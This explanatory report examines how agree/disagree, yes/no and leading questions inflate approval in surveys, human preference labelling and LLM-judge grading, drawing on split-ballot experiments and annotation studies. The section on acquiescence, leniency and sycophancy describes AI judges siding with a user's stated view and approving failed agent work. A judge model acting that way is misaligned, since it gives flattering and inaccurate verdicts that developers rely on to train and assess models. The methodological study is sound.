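# Agree/Disagree, Yes/No and Leading Questions in Human Feedback and Model-Graded Evaluation

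## What agreement-inviting questions are and where AI evaluation uses them

AI developers rely on people, and increasingly on other AI models, to grade their models' outputs. Graders are often asked agreement-inviting questions, such as "Is this response helpful?" or "Do you agree that this answer is correct?", which state or suggest one answer and ask the respondent to accept or reject it. Survey researchers have distrusted such questions for decades because some people tend to answer "agree", "yes" or "true" whatever the question is. This tendency is called acquiescence, or yea-saying. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, cites an estimate of around 10% for the size of the effect in people.

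Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the capital of Australia and the year the federal parliament first met there. The chatbot replies, "Canberra, in 1901." The city is right, but the year is wrong because parliament sat in Melbourne until 1927. A grader might see any of five questions about this answer.

| Format | Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Agree/disagree | "This answer is accurate." Do you agree or disagree? | Agree; disagree |
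| Yes/no | Is this answer accurate? | Yes; no |
| Leading | An expert has checked this answer. It is accurate, isn't it? | Yes; no |
| Item-specific scale | How accurate is this answer? | Not at all; slightly; moderately; very; completely accurate |
| Forced choice | Which is more accurate, response A (1901) or response B (1927)? | A; B |

The agree/disagree format presents a statement and asks for a verdict on it. *Writing Survey Questions*, a guide from the US polling organisation Pew Research Center, lists it among the most common survey formats but recommends offering a choice between alternative statements instead. A yes/no question drops the statement but still names only one verdict, in this case "accurate" and not "inaccurate". A leading question also signals, through its wording or context, which answer the asker expects. Here the tag "isn't it?" and the mention of an expert both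 do that.

An item-specific scale has response options that name the quality being rated, so the grader places the answer on the scale instead of accepting or rejecting a claim about it. In a forced choice, the grader must pick between stated alternatives, which can be two responses, as in the table, or two verdicts on a single response ("Is this answer accurate or inaccurate?").

The half-right answer about Canberra shows another weakness of the yes/no format besides acquiescence. Each grader has to decide for themselves how much error still counts as "accurate". The scale at least offers "moderately accurate" as an option.

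Small changes in wording can also make the meaning of "yes" unclear. Braun asked large language models about the same legal clauses in five ways, starting with a neutral choice between "Valid" and "Void", then using questions such as "Is this clause valid?" and "Do you agree that this clause is valid?". Answering "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" accepts the clause. Braun points out that the meaning of a "yes" to "Don't you agree...?" is not always clear.

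### Where AI evaluation asks them

In preference labelling, people rate or compare responses and developers train models on the labels. In the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare pairs of responses, and developers train a separate reward model to predict the annotators' preferences, then fine-tune the language model to score well with the reward model (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*). In a typical question, from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants saw two responses side by side and rated which one they would prefer to receive, on a five-point scale from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better".

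A comparison like that contains no statement for a yea-sayer to agree with. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, labellers ranked four to nine responses at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. For each pair, the reward model's loss is −log σ(r_w − r_l), where r_w and r_l are its scores for the preferred and rejected responses and σ is the logistic function. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so a general tendency to approve would raise both equally and cancel out.

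But annotators who compare responses often answer agreement-inviting questions as well. The InstructGPT labellers also filled in eleven binary items for each output, among them "Hallucination" and "Gives harmful advice". In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), annotators chose which of two responses they preferred overall and marked whether each one leaked sensitive information and whether it omitted something the task needed. The guidelines in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) use checkboxes, which annotators tick if they feel that the label applies. A checkbox is a yes/no question in which an empty box counts as "no", but an empty box can also mean that the annotator didn't consider the label.

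AI models also do this labelling. A prompt in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) instructs a model to "choose the most helpful and honest response" of two. Just before that, it directs the model to consider "did this response represent a thoughtful, honest, and reasonable attempt" to help. The forced choice therefore includes a yes/no question, and the question's wording is rather flattering to the response.

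In red-team grading, people or programs try to provoke a model into a harmful response, and graders decide whether they succeeded. Raters for the dataset described in *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) judged conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. The raters answered "No" (safe), "Yes" (unsafe) or "Unsure" to questions about problems such as harm, bias and misinformation. *SimBench* (2025), a later benchmark that reuses the ratings, words the overall question as "do you perceive it to be unsafe overall for any reason?"

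In *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), two annotators rated each of 8,360 adversarial dialogues on a four-point scale for whether the chatbot had broken a specified rule, and each explained their rating in writing. If the two ratings differed by two or more points, a third person read both explanations and gave another rating.

An LLM judge is a large language model that a developer prompts to grade a model's output. The prompts are often bare yes/no questions. *When Wording Steers the Evaluation* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) includes the prompt "is the following TEXT toxic?" Other prompts use a rubric, a checklist of criteria that are each either met or not met. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) studies rubrics whose verdicts become the reward in training, so the judge's answers directly shape the next model.

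### The meaning of "yes" sets the direction of the error

A bias towards answering "yes" makes the model under test look better only when "yes" is the favourable answer, as in "Is this response helpful?" If the question is "Is this response unsafe?", extra yeses raise the reported failure rate and make the model look worse than it is. Opinion research has the same problem. *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions* concerns surveys that ask people whether they agree with a false claim, so people who tend to agree with any statement can be counted as believing the claim.

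Even a slight tendency to say "yes" wrongly can add up over many questions, as in DICES. Raters of the smaller of its two sets judged each conversation on 16 safety criteria, and a "Yes" to any of them is a reason to consider the conversation unsafe. If a rater wrongly said "yes" to just 1% of such questions, independently each time, the chance of at least one false "yes" on a safe conversation would be 1 − 0.99^16, or about 15%. This figure is only an illustration, since real errors are surely not independent.

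Many forms mix items where "yes" is favourable with items where it indicates a fault. Of the eleven binary items in the InstructGPT study, "yes" is clearly favourable for one, whether the output satisfies a constraint in the instruction. For most of the others, it indicates a fault. A labeller who tends to answer "yes" would make the model look better at following constraints and worse at nearly everything else.

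A rubric can combine criteria that raise the score when met with criteria that lower it. In the scheme that Plesner and colleagues use for medical questions, each criterion has a positive or negative weight. The reward is the sum of the weights of the criteria marked "met", divided by the sum of the positive weights. For the Canberra answer, a rubric might give +6 for naming the right city, +4 for giving the right year and −5 for padding the answer with irrelevant material. An accurate judge marks only the city as met, so the reward is 6/10, or 0.6. A judge that marks everything as met returns (6 + 4 − 5)/10, or 0.5, which is too low. If the rubric had no padding criterion, the same judge would return 1.0.

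It is not entirely clear how much such mistakes damage the trained model. Plesner and colleagues found that judges that agreed more closely with a strong reference judge were not consistently better to train with, although very weak judges could harm training. They did not separate errors by type, so their result does not show whether errors that consistently lean in one direction do more damage than scattered ones.

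A metric's name also doesn't show whether a pull towards "yes" would raise or lower the score. OpenAI reports one safety evaluation, on combined text and image inputs, as the share of outputs that are "not_unsafe", where higher is better. A grader could produce that number by answering "Is this output unsafe?" or "Is this output free of unsafe content?", and a pull towards "yes" would lower the score with the first question and raise it with the second. Survey designers try to limit this problem by balancing the items, so that "yes" counts for the rated object about as often as against it.

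### Acquiescence, leniency, sycophancy and position effects

A high approval rate can have several causes, and people mix up the terms for them. Acquiescence here means a tendency to answer "yes" or "agree" regardless of what the question asks. To detect it, evaluators can ask about the same item in opposite wordings, such as "Is it toxic?" and "Is it non-toxic?". A grader who says "yes" to both has contradicted themselves. Over many items, acquiescence produces more double yeses than double noes.

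Hwang and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5 contradicted itself in this way. They asked it whether a response gave concrete guidance towards a prohibited goal, in this case a video game glorifying violence against civilians, and then whether the response avoided giving such guidance. It answered "Yes" both times, citing the response's specific design elements in one rationale and its lack of concrete detail in the other. A single case is little evidence of which way a judge leans, and GPT-5 answered "No" to both wordings about a different response. Models can also lean towards "no" overall, as those Braun tested did in English, regardless of what "no" meant.

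Leniency is a judge's tendency to approve bad outputs. It concerns the standard applied to the work, so it would persist if the question were reworded. When an agent has failed a task, a lenient judge answers "yes" to "Did the agent complete the task?" and "no" to "Did the agent fail?" These answers are consistent with each other, but both are wrong. Measuring leniency requires outputs already known to be bad and a count of how many the judge approves. *OSReward* (2026), a test of judges that grade AI agents operating computers, found a large group that accepted almost everything, including failures, and a smaller strict group. A result like that establishes leniency, but does not by itself show whether judges favor the word "yes". *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "agreeableness bias" for judges that confirm good work and fail to reject bad work, which this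 report calls leniency.

Sycophancy means siding with a user's stated view. An evaluator can test for it by changing that view while keeping the output and the question fixed. For example, the evaluator can add "I think this answer is right" to the prompt, then replace it with "I think this answer is wrong", and check whether the verdict changes to match. A sycophantic judge will say "no" if the user seems to want a "no", so counting yeses can miss sycophancy. A stated opinion in a grading prompt also makes the question leading, and sycophancy is one way a judge can respond to a leading question.

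A position effect is a change of answer caused only by the order in which options or responses appear. Pew notes that people tend to pick options near the top of a list when they read it and later ones when they hear it over the telephone. Swapping A and B tests for this effect in judges that compare two responses. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) uses the term "position flip rate" for the share of verdicts that change after the swap. It warns that asking the same question again will not reveal the problem, since a judge that always picks A gives the same answer every time. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the small model Qwen3-1.7B changed 32% of its verdicts after the swap, and the much stronger MiniMax-M2.7 still changed 14.7%.

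A preference that flips when the responses are reordered may reflect ordinary inconsistency rather than a position effect. When ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their comparisons three days later, they preferred the same response only 68% of the time. Evaluators need to subtract inconsistency of that size before attributing flips to order. A position effect can also look like acquiescence, because "yes" usually comes before "no" in the list of permitted answers. Reversing that list in half of the prompts helps to separate the two.

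### True positive rate and true negative rate

Two rates measure a judge's leniency. The true positive rate is the share of good outputs that the judge approves, and the true negative rate is the share of bad outputs that it rejects. To calculate either rate, someone must first establish which outputs are good, usually through careful human grading. The following example uses an invented judge that grades 100 outputs, of which 80 are good.

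| | Judge approves | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good outputs | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Bad outputs | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| All outputs | 91 | 9 | 100 |

The true positive rate is 76/80, or 95%. The true negative rate is 5/20, or 25%. The judge reports that 91% of the outputs are good when 80% are. Its overall accuracy is 81%, which sounds respectable until one notices that a judge approving everything would score 80%. Jain and colleagues found this lopsided pattern in most of the 14 judges they tested, and they write the approval rate as

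approval rate = g × TPR + (1 − g) × (1 − TNR),

where g is the true share of good outputs and TPR and TNR are the two rates. With the numbers above, 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.91.

The table cannot show why the judge passed the 15 bad outputs. If the question was "Is this output good?", either a lenient judge or an acquiescent one could have produced these results. Asking "Is this output bad?" would distinguish them. A purely lenient judge would still pass 91 outputs. An acquiescent judge might say "yes" to 95% of questions whose right answer is "yes" and to 75% of those whose right answer is "no". It would then label 19 of the 20 bad outputs and 60 of the 80 good ones as bad, and its approval rate would drop from 91% to 21%.

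## How far agreement formats raise approval in surveys

Survey researchers look for acquiescence in people in much the same way, by comparing answers to two wordings of a question. People who are asked both wordings may notice the repetition and try to stay consistent, so researchers usually run a split-ballot experiment, dividing a sample at random and giving each half a different wording. Pew Research Center explains in its guide that random assignment makes the two groups essentially identical, so a significant difference in their answers must come from the wording.

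Pew ran an experiment of this kind on a values question it asks regularly, comparing an agree/disagree statement with a choice between two statements. The two formats produced very different overall results, and the pattern of answers among people with more and less formal education also changed.

### The classic experiments

In 1974 the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, asked half of its respondents whether they agreed that "most men are better suited emotionally for politics than are most women". The other half could say that men were better suited, that women were, or that the two were equally suited. In the agree/disagree half, 47.0% said men were better suited, compared with 33.1% in the other half. *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments* (Schuman and Scott, 1988) describes a repeat of the experiment in 1982. Fewer people held the view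 by then, with 37.7% endorsing it in the agree/disagree half and 24.4% in the other, but the gap was still 13.3 points, compared with 13.9 in 1974. With around 700 people in each group, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 5 points.

Acquiescence may not explain the whole gap, because the choice version mentioned that men and women might be equally suited and the agree/disagree version didn't. Some people may have picked that answer only because they heard it. *Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) notes that stating a real alternative often changes the results a great deal, and that in several experiments the alternative arguably introduced a new issue. Just adding "or oppose" to "Do you favour X?" generally makes little difference. This suggests that an evaluation team won't gain much by changing "Is this response helpful?" to "Is this response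 helpful or not?"

Two exactly opposite statements make a cleaner comparison. The sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked one group whether they agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime, and another group whether they agreed that social conditions were more to blame than individuals. If only the content mattered, as many people should have agreed with the first statement as disagreed with the second. Kalton and Schuman report that 59.6% agreed with the first, but only 43.2% disagreed with the second. If everyone else in the second group agreed, then most people in each group agreed with the statement they were given, even though the statements were opposites.

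A simple model helps to interpret these numbers. Suppose that a share c of people agree with anything, while the rest answer according to their views, and a share p of the rest blame individuals. Then

agree with the first statement = c + (1 − c)p,

disagree with the second statement = (1 − c)p.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives c = 59.6% − 43.2% = 16.4%. Dividing 43.2% by 1 − c gives p ≈ 52%. So opinion was split almost evenly, and the two wordings were off in opposite directions, each by about 8 points, or half the gap between them.

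In this model, acquiescence adds c(1 − p) to the approval rate, so it raises approval more when the rated object is worse. With the same c, a chatbot whose answers are good 90% of the time would gain less than 2 points, and one whose answers are good 10% of the time would gain almost 15. Acquiescence would multiply the difference between the two chatbots by 1 − c, which shrinks it but doesn't reverse their order. A developer who asks the same question about two models should therefore still be able to tell which is better. The survey on men, women and politics gives some support for this, since both versions of the question showed a similar fall over eight years (9.3 and 8.7 points).

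Real people don't fit the model neatly. Schuman and Presser called their chapter on the subject "The Acquiescence Quagmire", and according to Effortmark's *Book review* (2011), a summary of the book for designers, they found the effects much less clear-cut than they had expected. They criticised a 1960 study by Lenski and Leggett for treating contradictory answers to two statements as a sign of acquiescence. One statement said it was hardly fair to bring children into the world, and the other said children born today had a wonderful future. A person can sensibly reject both, because the future may be neither awful nor wonderful. Similarly, someone who blames individuals and society equally should disagree with both crime statements, but such people can't explain the 16-point gap, because they raise the second figure relative to the first, which would make the gap smaller.

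Questions that are logical opposites can still differ in tone. In 1940 the pollster Elmo Roper asked Americans whether the country should "forbid" public speeches against democracy, and 54% said yes. When he asked a comparable group whether it should "allow" them, 75% said no. Acquiescence would produce the reverse, with more people saying yes to "forbid" than no to "allow". Presumably "forbid" sounded too harsh to some people who still would not "allow" the speeches. Schuman and Presser repeated the experiment in the 1970s and found the same asymmetry, with nearly 80% against forbidding the speeches and only about 55% in favour of allowing them. The choice of verb therefore changed the answers by more than 20 points, enough to hide any acquiescence. An evaluator who compares answers to "Is it safe?" and "Is it harmful?" could have the same problem.

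### What the 10% figure compares

*Question and Questionnaire Design* (Krosnick and Presser, 2009), a handbook chapter, estimates acquiescence in people at around 10% by averaging the results of older experiments. The estimate is based on three kinds of comparison.

| Comparison | Studies | Average result | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree with a statement, or disagree with its opposite | 10 | 52% and 42% | 10 points |
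| Agree with a statement, or pick the same view in a forced choice | 8 | Not given separately | 14 points |
| Agree with both a statement and its reversal, or disagree with both | 7 | 22% and 10% | 12 points |

The forced-choice comparison gives the largest number, perhaps because it also picks up the effect of naming an alternative. The two comparisons that use opposite statements actually measure the same quantity. Everyone who agrees with a statement either agrees with its opposite too or rejects it. Everyone who disagrees with the opposite either accepted the original statement or rejected both. The people who accept the statement and reject its opposite appear in both groups and drop out when one is subtracted from the other:

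(agree with the statement) − (disagree with its opposite) = (agree with both) − (disagree with both).

So the 10% is the share of people who agreed with both statements minus the share who disagreed with both. It is easily misread as the share of people who acquiesce. University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Tipping scales*, for example, describes acquiescence as the tendency for roughly 10% of respondents to become yea-sayers. In the seven studies that counted double answers, 22% of people agreed with both statements, but many of them may just have been careless. Someone who flips a coin for each answer will agree with both a quarter of the time and disagree with both a quarter of the time, so the subtraction cancels out that kind of carelessness and leaves only the net tendency to agree.

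In the simple model above, a 10-point gap between opposite wordings would turn a true approval rate of 50% into 55%, and one of 80% into 82%, so an agreement-inviting question doesn't simply add 10 points to an approval rate. The averages come from a then-unpublished review by Krosnick and Fabrigar, and the chapter gives no range around them. Individual questions can differ from the average, as the crime question did.

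Krosnick and Presser cite an average correlation of only −0.22 between answers to opposite statements across 41 studies. Perfectly consistent respondents would produce −1. Acquiescence could explain the gap, but so could random error, as they acknowledge, so the figure alone is weak evidence of acquiescence.

Yes/no and true/false questions show similar effects. People answer factual yes/no questions correctly far more often when the right answer is "yes". A grader with the same pattern would have a higher true positive rate than true negative rate on a question like "Is this answer accurate?" Krosnick and Presser recommend replacing agree/disagree, true/false and yes/no formats with scales that name the quality being rated.

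A format that produces more yes answers is not always less accurate. In another experiment, Pew Research Center asked people about bad experiences, such as a health insurer denying them coverage. Some answered yes or no to each item, and others ticked all the items that applied. The yes/no version produced consistently higher figures, which Pew concluded were more accurate. People may have skipped some boxes in the other version, as annotators can with checkboxes on labelling forms.

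### Why people say yes

Krosnick and Presser favour the explanation that agreeing saves effort. To answer a question carefully, a person has to interpret it, search their memory for relevant information, combine that information into a judgement and match the judgement to one of the available answers. A tired or bored respondent may do these steps sloppily and settle for the first acceptable answer. Some skip the remembering and judging entirely and look to the question itself for an answer that is easy to pick and defend, such as agreeing with a statement. Krosnick calls these shortcuts satisficing, a term he borrowed from Herbert Simon.

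If this is right, people should acquiesce more when a question is hard or when they have less ability or motivation to answer it well. The studies Krosnick and Presser review mostly fit this prediction. Acquiescence is more common on difficult questions, after many earlier questions, and among people who enjoy thinking less. These findings are a reason to worry about labellers who grade hard material for hours. But they mostly come from comparing different people or questions. When Krosnick and Presser wrote, they knew of no evidence that simplifying a question or motivating the respondent would reduce acquiescence.

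Politeness may also explain acquiescence, as may deference to people of higher social status. Pew's guide lends this some support, reporting that acquiescence is more pronounced when an interviewer is present than when people fill in a questionnaire by themselves. But several studies found more acquiescence over the telephone than face to face, where politeness ought to be strongest, and others found more among people who care less about making a good impression. The cause matters for AI evaluation because labellers often work alone at a screen, where acquiescence should largely disappear if it were mainly politeness towards an interviewer, but not if it were a habit of saving effort.

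Acquiescence also seems to be partly a personal trait. People who agree a lot with one set of statements tend to agree a lot with others, and the reliability of this tendency averaged 0.65 across 29 studies. Its consistency over time was about 0.75 after one month, 0.67 after four months and 0.35 after four years. Some researchers have therefore tried to identify habitual yea-sayers with large sets of questions and adjust their answers. Krosnick and Presser doubt that this can remove the whole effect, because the circumstances of the interview also influence how much people acquiesce. Similarly, a labeller's yea-saying score on a short qualification test might be a poor predictor of how much they acquiesce in the last hour of a shift.

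People may also treat "agree" as a default when they don't know the answer. In experiments from the 1950s, participants guessed whether an experimenter was thinking of "agree" or "disagree", and they chose "agree" much more often. They had heard no statement to judge, so the preference must have come from the answer options or from what they expected of such a task.

When a question names both sides, uncertainty alone does not seem to push people toward either one. In a second experiment from the 1974 survey, Schuman and Scott describe a question about whether local courts dealt "too harshly or not harshly enough" with criminals. Only 6.8% volunteered that they didn't know, but 29.0% said they didn't have enough information when the question offered that option. Many unsure people had evidently been giving an opinion in the first version. Yet among those who gave an opinion, 84% said "not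 harshly enough" in the first version and 85% in the second, so the unsure people had divided in about the same way as everyone else. This one result suggests that uncertainty turns into agreement mainly when the question states only one side.

Saving effort explains more of these findings than politeness does. It can also explain why respondents default to "agree" when they don't know the answer, since that saves effort too.

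### Who acquiesces more

Krosnick and Presser list less formal education, lower social status and lower scores on intelligence tests among the characteristics associated with acquiescence. According to Pew's guide, less educated and less informed people are more inclined to agree. The table illustrates such a pattern for the question about men, women and politics, giving the percentage who endorsed the view that men are better suited.

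| Years of schooling | Agree/disagree, 1974 | Choice, 1974 | Gap | Agree/disagree, 1982 | Choice, 1982 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 56.6 | 33.3 | 23.3 | 54.5 | 32.7 | 21.8 |
| 12 | 44.5 | 37.5 | 7.0 | 36.7 | 22.2 | 14.5 |
| 13 or more | 38.7 | 28.1 | 10.6 | 24.3 | 19.9 | 4.4 |

The gap was largest among the least educated in both years. A researcher who used only the agree/disagree version would have concluded that education strongly affected people's views, when much of that difference came from the format. But the statistical evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The link between education and the format effect was only borderline significant in 1974 and weaker still in later telephone surveys, though it did pass the usual significance threshold in 1982.

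More recent data raise a different doubt, about the quality of survey respondents. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* repeated experiments in which Hill and Roberts had used reversed statements to measure political beliefs. The replication found a link between education and acquiescence on Lucid, an online marketplace for survey respondents. The link disappeared in a larger and better panel, where acquiescence was about a third as common. On questions about recent conspiracy theories, acquiescence was highest among Lucid respondents who claimed to have postgraduate degrees, whereas it has traditionally been higher among less educated people. The paper attributes these results to inattentive and fraudulent respondents, and finds that attention checks alone do not fully solve the problem.

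A link between education and acquiescence in online data may therefore reflect who lies about their education. Pew's study of online respondents found that comparisons between ethnic or cultural groups can be distorted in the same way. This does not refute the older findings, most of which predate online marketplaces.

### Yea-saying among paid online respondents

*No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 11,114 American adults, conducted in November 2024 with a sample from the Lucid marketplace. People sign up to such marketplaces themselves and earn a small reward for each survey. This attracts what Pew calls bogus respondents, who make no effort to answer truthfully and try to finish as many surveys as possible.

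To find them, Pew used four trap questions to which the true answer is almost certainly "no":

- Do you use Fizzypress? (Pew invented this social media platform; 6% said yes.)
- Did you receive payments from the United States Railroad Administration in 2023? (The agency closed in 1920; 9% said yes.)
- Have you ever visited the International Space Station? (10% said yes.)
- Have you ever served on a Polar-class icebreaker? (Shipyards built only two; 8% said yes.)

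In total, 1,963 people, or 18% of the sample, said "yes" to at least one trap question. Before any screening, 7% of respondents also said "yes" to ten or more of 15 other yes/no questions. After Pew removed everyone who had fallen for a trap, 1% did. In a 2023 comparison that used 16 questions, 8% of online opt-in respondents said "yes" to ten or more, compared with 1% to 2% of respondents in panels recruited by random sampling.

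Part of the drop from 7% to 1% follows from the method. The traps were also yes/no questions, and "yes" was always the wrong answer, so removing people who said "yes" to these absurd questions was bound to remove people who say "yes" to everything. Two measures that do not depend on saying "yes" are better evidence that the traps caught careless respondents. The share of nonsensical or otherwise problematic written answers fell from 12% to 7%, and the average advantage an answer gained from appearing first in the list fell from 7 points to 3.

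Random clicking cannot explain most of the yea-saying. Someone who answered 15 yes/no questions by coin flip would say "yes" ten or more times about 15% of the time, so nearly half of the sample would have had to answer at random for 7% to reach ten. The bogus respondents had a reason to prefer "yes", because many surveys look for particular groups, such as users of a product, and a "yes" can make a person eligible. They also seem to have favoured whichever candidate had won. Those with ten or more yeses claimed to have voted for Donald Trump over Kamala Harris by a margin of 30 points. In the earlier study, about the 2020 election, similar respondents claimed to have preferred Joe Biden by 34 to 51 points.

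The survey also shows how bogus answers can create a false difference between groups. Before screening, 13% of people who identified as Hispanic said "yes" to ten or more questions, nearly twice the overall rate. After screening with the trap questions, no demographic group exceeded 2%. According to Mercer, insincere respondents often claim to be Hispanic, possibly because surveys seek out Hispanic people or because many surveys measure Hispanic ethnicity with a yes/no question.

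Checking identities made the problem worse. When Pew kept only respondents whose names and addresses it could match to voter records, the share with ten or more yes answers rose to 12%. Many honest people had declined to give their details, while some bogus respondents gave details that passed the check. A commercial screening service did almost as well as the traps, cutting the share to 2%, but it flagged nearly half the sample.

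The 1% doesn't prove that acquiescence had vanished, because Pew's measure catches only people who say "yes" to almost everything. Someone who answers honestly but says "yes" to the two or three questions they are unsure about would pass every trap question and never reach ten yeses. The older split-ballot experiments detect this milder tendency, which can bias an approval rate even after the obvious cheats are removed.

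Paid online labellers who grade AI responses may face similar incentives. A labeller who earns a fixed sum per item gains by working fast, and one who must qualify for a task gains by claiming the right background. If the form asks "Is this response helpful?", a few people who always click "yes" will raise the score of every model they grade. Developers can easily add trap items to the form, such as a plainly useless response.

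Pew's 7% comes from survey respondents, so it does not establish the rate of yea-saying among labellers. Pew's respondents answered questions about themselves, and nobody could check most of the answers, whereas a labeller judges a text that a second person can read. A developer can also train labellers, compare their work and stop hiring the careless ones. Even among survey platforms, results from one sample do not automatically generalise. *The Burden for High-Quality Online Data Collection Lies With Researchers* (Cuskley and Sulik, 2024) discusses a study on Amazon's crowdwork platform MTurk that judged only 14 of its 529 participants to be "human beings". Readers took the resulting 2.6% as a fact about MTurk in general, although the study made no such claim.

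## Asking human labellers and red-team graders

Only experiments on labellers can show how much they acquiesce. Researchers have tested how the layout of a labelling task changes the labels, but there does not seem to be a published experiment that randomly assigned labellers to either an agree/disagree question or a different format.

### The layout of the task

In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) paid 917 American crowdworkers to label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. They randomly assigned each worker to one of five layouts, and three workers labelled each tweet in each layout. All the workers read the same definitions and examples.

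| Layout | Offensive language (%) | Hate speech (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A: both labels on one screen; tick one, both or "neither" | 51.6 | 26.8 |
| B: two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8 | 29.6 |
| C: two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5 | 28.2 |
| D: hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language for all | 54.4 | 33.5 |
| E: offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech for all | 59.0 | 31.8 |

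The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. The other four layouts averaged 57.7% for offensive language and 30.8% for hate speech, which is 6 and 4 points higher. As in Pew's comparison of yes/no questions with tick-all lists, people may have skipped boxes on the single screen, or they may have said "yes" too readily in the other layouts. Kern and colleagues suggest that some workers ticked one suitable box and moved on, or that seeing the two labels side by side made workers draw a sharper line between them. Their data can't show which of these explanations is right. They also describe an earlier experiment, by some of the same researchers, in which workers labelled more content as offensive on one screen (40.0%) than on two (about 34% to 35%).

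None of the layouts tested agreement wording, since none asked workers to agree with a statement, answer a reversed question or use a scale. But layouts D and E provide weak evidence against the idea that tired people say "yes" more. Workers went through up to 50 tweets for one label, then saw the same tweets again for the other. If fatigue had pushed them towards "yes", the second label should have been more common. Instead, both labels were less common when they came second (54.4% against 59.0% for offensive language, and 31.8% against 33.5% for hate speech). The evidence is weak because workers who had already labelled a tweet once may have been reluctant to add a second label, and 50 tweets is much less than a full shift's work.

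The layout also affected models trained on the labels. Kern and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, on the labels from each layout and tested it on labels from all five. For offensive language, balanced accuracy (the average of the true positive and true negative rates) was 77.2% with training labels from layout A and 79.2% to 80.2% with those from the others. For hate speech, it ranged from 68.1% (layout C) to 70.4% (layout B). Using the same layout for training and testing did not help, so a mismatch between the two doesn't explain the gaps. We can't tell from these scores which layout was the most accurate, because the test labels came from the same layouts and hate speech has no agreed right answers.

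In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026), seven large language models labelled the same tweets. Asking for both labels together lowered the rate of offensive-language labels by 6.0 points in people and raised it by 2.7 points in the models. The difference would fit the idea that people skip boxes, since people could leave a box empty but the models had to write a verdict for each label. Whatever the cause, a pilot with human labellers is a poor guide to how the same change will affect an LLM judge. Reiter and colleagues also kept the wording constant, so they did not test acquiescence.

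### Other comparisons of formats

Some labellers review labels that an AI model has already filled in. This is much like answering a question that invites agreement, because leaving a label alone accepts it. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators who liked AI less were more accurate at this task, mainly because they corrected more of the wrong suggestions. More than half of the annotators had skipped the survey about attitudes to AI, and this group performed much like the annotators who liked AI more. Labellers may leave errors uncorrected because they habitually agree or because they trust AI.

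*Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026) used two formats with the same participants. Annotations by a human and by an AI model did about equally well when participants rated their agreement with them sentence by sentence. Asked to choose between the annotators overall, 43.9% preferred the AI, 23.4% preferred the human and the rest had no preference. Acquiescence probably doesn't explain why the two formats gave different results, because in the simple model from the survey experiments, acquiescence of 10% would shrink a difference between the annotators by only a tenth. A likelier reason is that one question covered single sentences and the other covered each annotator's work as a whole. The paper suggests that the AI's style and structure won people over in the overall judgement.

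A small group of annotators in *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) agreed with each other most when they used binary labels. Comparing two sentences took twice as long and produced the least agreement. These are drawbacks of comparisons, but high agreement on binary labels doesn't rule out acquiescence, because two annotators who both tend to say yes will agree with each other.

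Social media companies also ask users to rate individual posts. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop with staff from seven platforms. Several participants reported that users often answer differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would anger people in general. These questions look similar but are about different people, so they differ partly in content.

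Several participants also said it was hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. One reason is that some questions set a low standard. Many posts are "worth your time", so asking about that barely separates good posts from excellent ones. A YouTube survey addressed this by offering "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding", with only one unfavourable option. The workshop paper doesn't report how common ratings of 4 or 5 were. Those ratings may not reflect acquiescence at all, since platforms choose posts they expect each user to like.

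### Questions in published projects

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists binary assent, rankings and free-form writing among the formats for human feedback, and notes that technical reports often justify their choices only partly or not at all. Two early projects described their tasks in more detail. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) explains how DeepMind trained its chatbot Sparrow with 23 rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice". *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes 38,961 attacks by crowdworkers on Anthropic's models. The table shows which way a yea-sayer would skew the results of both projects and of two simpler kinds of feedback.

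| Task | What the rater does | What a yea-sayer would inflate |
|---|---|---|
| Sparrow, rules | Tries to make the chatbot break a rule, then says whether it followed the rule | Rule-following, if "yes" means "followed" |
| Sparrow, preferences | Picks the best of several responses | Nothing |
| Anthropic, success | Rates their own attack from 0 ("Not successful") to 4 ("Very successful") | Attack success, if they drift towards the top |
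| Anthropic, comparison | Picks the more harmful of two responses | Nothing |
| BlenderBot 3, a chatbot from Meta | Gives binary feedback on each of the chatbot's turns | Approval, if "yes" means "good" |
| Thumbs buttons in chat products | Presses thumbs-up, thumbs-down or neither | Approval |

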